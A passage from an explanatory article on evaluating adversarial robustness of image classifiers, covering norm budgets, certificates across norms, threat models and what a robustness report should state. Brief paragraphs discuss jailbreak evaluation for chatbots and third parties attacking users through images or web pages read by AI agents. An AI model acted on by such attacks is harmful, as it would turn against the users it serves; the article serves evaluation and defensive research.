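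A single score for several norms also needs a rule for combining the results. An average can hide a weakness. The L-infinity network's three scores average 42.4%, not far below the 45.1% for Maini and colleagues' network, but its lowest score is 4.4% and theirs is 36.0%. A stricter rule is to count an image only if the network classifies it correctly under the attacks for every norm. This stricter score can't exceed the lowest score for any single norm and may be much lower.

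Under either rule, the norm against which a network appears weakest depends largely on the radii. For ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues use budgets of 40 for L1 and 3.0 for L2, whereas Croce and Hein used 255 and 2. At the first pair of budgets, one network by Singh and colleagues keeps 40.7% accuracy under L1 and 31.3% under L2, so it appears weaker against L2. The second pair has a smaller L2 budget and an L1 budget more than six times as large, which could only raise the network's L2 score and lower its L1 score, probably enough to reverse the order.

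### Restating a certificate in another norm

Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, while a certificate proves a lower bound. RobustBench includes one small network with a proven accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so the true figure lies between the two. Few robustness scores are known this precisely, but the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

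Because a change of ε in each of d coordinates has an L2 norm of √d × ε, a certificate for an L2 radius r covers the whole L-infinity ball of radius ε only if

ε ≤ r/√d.

The loss is worse for larger images. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers L-infinity changes of up to 2.3 steps of an 8-bit file. On an ImageNet image, √d is 388, so the same radius covers only 0.0013, or a third of a step. Since pixels change in whole steps, that certificate rules out no L-infinity attack on an 8-bit file.

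The factor √d is the worst case. Croce and Hein give the exact distances for networks built from ReLUs, simple units that output either their input or zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear within each. If the correct class leads another by a score gap g, and w is the gradient of that gap, the distance to the boundary between them is

g/‖w‖₁ in L-infinity, g/‖w‖₂ in L2 and g/‖w‖_∞ in L1.

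For weights w = (0.1, −0.7, 0.2, 0.05) and a gap of 0.21, the L2 distance to the decision boundary is 0.285 and the L-infinity distance is 0.2. Dividing the L2 distance by √4 gives 0.143, which underestimates the L-infinity distance. This conversion is exact only when all the weights have the same absolute value. The distance formulas hold only within the linear region, so a certified radius based on them can't extend past the region's edge, even if the decision boundary is farther away.

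Croce and Hein trained networks to push both the region edges and the class boundaries away from each image, measured in L1 and in L-infinity. These were the first networks with useful robustness proofs for every norm from L1 to L-infinity. If both are computed exactly, a certificate computed directly for the norm of interest is always at least as informative as one converted from another norm by the general inequality.

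### Which attackers stay inside a ball

All these scores assume an attacker who starts with someone else's input and changes it slightly. Gilmer and colleagues object that few real attackers are limited this way, while Carlini and colleagues defend the L_p ball as a precise minimum test. Both can be right, because a model that passes a minimum test may still fail on changes outside the ball.

So the dispute is largely about whether making a network more robust to perturbations within the budget also makes it more robust to those outside it. The evidence is mixed. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that tuning against norm-bounded attacks helped against most of their other attacks, but the L1 column in the table shows that L-infinity training may do little even against perturbations bounded in a different norm. RobustBench also lists uses of norm-robust networks that involve no attacker, such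 as transfer learning and making a network's decisions easier to interpret. These are good reasons to study norm-bounded robustness, but they don't address Gilmer and colleagues' objection, which is about security claims.

Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that the corresponding problems for language models are harder to define and to evaluate. An image benchmark has an exact set of permitted changes and a fixed correct label, whereas people can word a harmful request to a chatbot in endless ways, and someone has to judge whether the reply is harmful. The judgement can matter more than the budget, as it did when Yuan and colleagues lowered their threshold for success.

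The right budget depends partly on whether the attacker has to deceive a person. Someone who posts an altered image, hoping that another person will show it to an AI assistant, has to get it past that person. A limit on visibility therefore belongs in this threat model, although 8/255 is only a rough version of one. Someone who uploads an image to make a chatbot break its own rules has nobody to deceive and can submit pure noise, so a test at 8/255 will underestimate what they can do.

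If an AI agent reads web pages that its user never opens, a third party can attack the user without hiding anything from them. The agent's developer therefore needs robustness results from tests that don't limit how visible the changes are, even though the attacker is an outsider.

### What to report with a score

A reader can interpret a robustness score only if the report states:

- the norm, ε, and the scale of the values, including whether an L0 budget counts pixels or colour values
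- where in the processing the limit applies, and whether altered inputs must be valid files
- what the attacker wants and knows, and whether anyone else will see or hear the altered input
- the model's accuracy without an attack, and whether the score is a share of all inputs or only of those the model first got right
- the attacks, with their steps and restarts, and whether anyone adapted them to the defence
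- the norm and budget used in training, with results for at least one other norm
- the accuracy at several values of ε, from zero to a point where it falls to chance
- the number of test inputs, and any check that people still agree with the labels.

A robustness score is less certain when it is measured on fewer inputs. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about three points with 1,000 images and one point with 10,000. Comparing two models on the same images reduces the uncertainty, but a half-point lead on 1,000 images still amounts to only five images.

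A report of a text model's robustness score must include the edit limit and the similarity thresholds instead of the norm and ε, along with the program that computes each. For audio, it must include the norm and ε plus the sampling rate and the loudness of the original recording. For a model that takes several inputs, it must also include whether the attacker could change them all at once.

"The model is 74% robust" meets almost none of these requirements. A usable version would be: "The network classifies 93.68% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It classifies 73.71% correctly when AutoAttack, with full access to the network, can change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range while keeping it valid. Any wrong label counts as a success for the attack. Of the 2,629 images the network got wrong under attack, reviewers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object."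 A reader would still need the accuracy at other budgets and under other norms.
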